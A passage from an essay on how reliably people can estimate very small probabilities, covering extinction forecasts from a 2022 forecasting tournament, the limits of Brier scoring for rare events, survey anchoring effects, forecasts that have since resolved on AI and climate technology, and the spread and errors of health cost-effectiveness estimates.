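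| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000, or a flight a day for 820 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

Lotteries show that people can sometimes get probabilities below one in a million right, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. The organisers know how the draw works and sell enough tickets to check the odds against the results. An estimate of the chance of human extinction this century can't be checked in this way, because there is only one trial and nobody would be left to record a failure.

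Researchers can sometimes test an estimate of a rare disaster's probability indirectly. If the theory behind the estimate also predicts smaller and more frequent disasters, as a theory of asteroid impacts does, they can compare those predictions with the record. They still have to assume that the pattern continues up to the largest disasters.

The usual ways of scoring forecasters don't help much with rare events. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 100 questions, half about events that happen 50% of the time and half about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no special knowledge of the others scores 0.125. One who has no special knowledge of the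 rare events but is moderately good at the rest gets a better score, about 0.1.

For still rarer events, the score is practically useless. If the true chance is one in a million, a forecaster who says one in a billion scores worse on average than one who says one in a million, but only by about 10⁻¹² per question. Distinguishing that difference from chance variation in the results would take an enormous number of questions.

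People can still usefully distinguish between moderately small probabilities. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017) used data from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament to test whether exact percentages carry more information than vaguer categories. Jeffrey Friedman, a coauthor, said in an account published by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision usually helped most when forecasters described very small probabilities. But his example was the difference between 5% and 2%, and 2% is 20 million times as large as one in a billion.

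### Forecasts of human extinction

The extinction forecasts in Tarsney's calculation came from a 2022 forecasting tournament for specialists and superforecasters. Participants answered questions on their own, then exchanged arguments for months, and could earn money by persuading others. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, which left the median forecast for extinction by 2100 at 6% among specialists and 1% among superforecasters. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 20% for specialists and 9% for superforecasters.

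Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially. They think it makes more sense if participants were seeking support for what they already believed, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The choice of participants may also have affected the gap. About 42% of the specialists had attended a meeting of effective altruists, whose movement takes extinction risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

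Individual forecasters disagreed far more than the medians show. When superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest answer above zero.

The researchers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median answer for extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, they asked the same group to complete the phrase "1 in X", after showing them examples such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

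The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it doesn't show which mattered more. The examples may have lowered people's answers, just as a percentage scale may raise them by making 1% feel like the smallest natural answer. Nobody ran the same test on the specialists or superforecasters. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on them, because most specialists already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is reasonable, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change their answers 750-fold. In Tarsney's calculation, replacing a 1% risk with 1 in 15 million raises the cost of saving a life from 25 cents to $37,500, which makes public health the better choice.

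Other research suggests that asking people about a very small probability changes how they judge it. The organisers' *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* explains that people usually treat very small probabilities as zero, but give them too much weight when asked to consider them. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* also describes a tendency to overestimate the chance of rare events and avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1. This could make a survey's extinction forecasts too high, unlike the Shuttle managers' figure, which was far too low.

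### Forecasts that have come due

Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025), the organisers scored 38 of the 172 questions and found that participants had underestimated AI and overestimated climate technology.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance | 8.6% chance | It did, in July 2025 |
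| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 320,000 tonnes | 600,000 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes |

Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend.

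Forecasters' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their extinction forecasts. The most and least accurate forecasters had similar views about the risks by 2100, so the organisers couldn't use short-term accuracy to judge whose extinction forecasts to trust, as they had hoped to do.

Forecasters kept underestimating AI after the tournament. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in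 about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

Automated forecasters have made the same mistake. Scott Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, yet in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. One such surprise is weak evidence of a systematic error, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, but a run of surprises in the same direction is much stronger evidence.

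Todd found that the leaders of AI companies, by contrast, had been slightly too optimistic. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on measurable targets had been about 65% as fast as in their own unusually fast scenario, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output yet.

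These results are a good reason to update extinction forecasts that assumed slow progress. In the 2022 tournament, for instance, superforecasters gave about a 1% chance that Bostrom would say by 2030 that human-level AI exists. But faster progress doesn't establish how likely AI is to cause extinction.

Longer forecasts can also be scored if someone keeps a record of them. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. They found that specialists had predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists. So expertise can help over decades, at least on questions about slow changes that have happened before.

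### How much benefits differ

The size of a benefit is sometimes easier to measure than the odds of achieving it, and some ways of helping people appear to be far better than others. In *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (2013), Ord compared published estimates for 108 health programmes in poor countries. For the same money, the best provided about 15,000 times as many years of healthy life as the worst, and about 60 times as many as the median. A bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a spread of about 0.8 orders of magnitude would produce a range like this. On such a curve, the best fifth of programmes provide more than four fifths of the total benefit.

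But some of that range comes from errors. In 2011 GiveWell checked one of the most impressive figures from the same set of estimates, the cost of gaining a year of healthy life by treating intestinal worms, and found five mistakes in the calculation. The published figure was $3.41, and the corrected figure was about $326.

Errors in estimates make very large benefits look more common than they are, even when the errors are as likely to lower an estimate as to raise it. Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and the estimates have independent errors of the same size. The variances add, so the published estimates have a standard deviation of about 1.4 orders of magnitude. The best 1% of programmes are really at least 210 times as good as the median, but the top 1% of published estimates start at about 1,950 times. A programme with an estimate of 1,950 has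 an even chance of being less than 44 times as good as the median. This tendency for the highest estimates to be too high is called the optimizer's curse.

These figures can also replace the invented prior in the running example. With a spread of 0.8 orders of magnitude, and an error of four orders in the estimate of 32 million lives, the long shot is worth about ten lives if a typical use of the money saves one life. If a typical use saves a hundredth of a life, the long shot is worth about 0.12 lives, and the safe bet is better.

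This is the best-supported prior for comparing health programmes, but it may be much too narrow for research on extinction. Ord's list contains treatments that people had already tried and costed, whereas research can fail completely or achieve something like the eradication of smallpox. Measured differences between programmes span about four powers of ten, while the long shot's possible benefits in the running example reach 14 powers of ten above the safe bet's. Nobody has observed enough speculative projects to know how likely benefits that large are.
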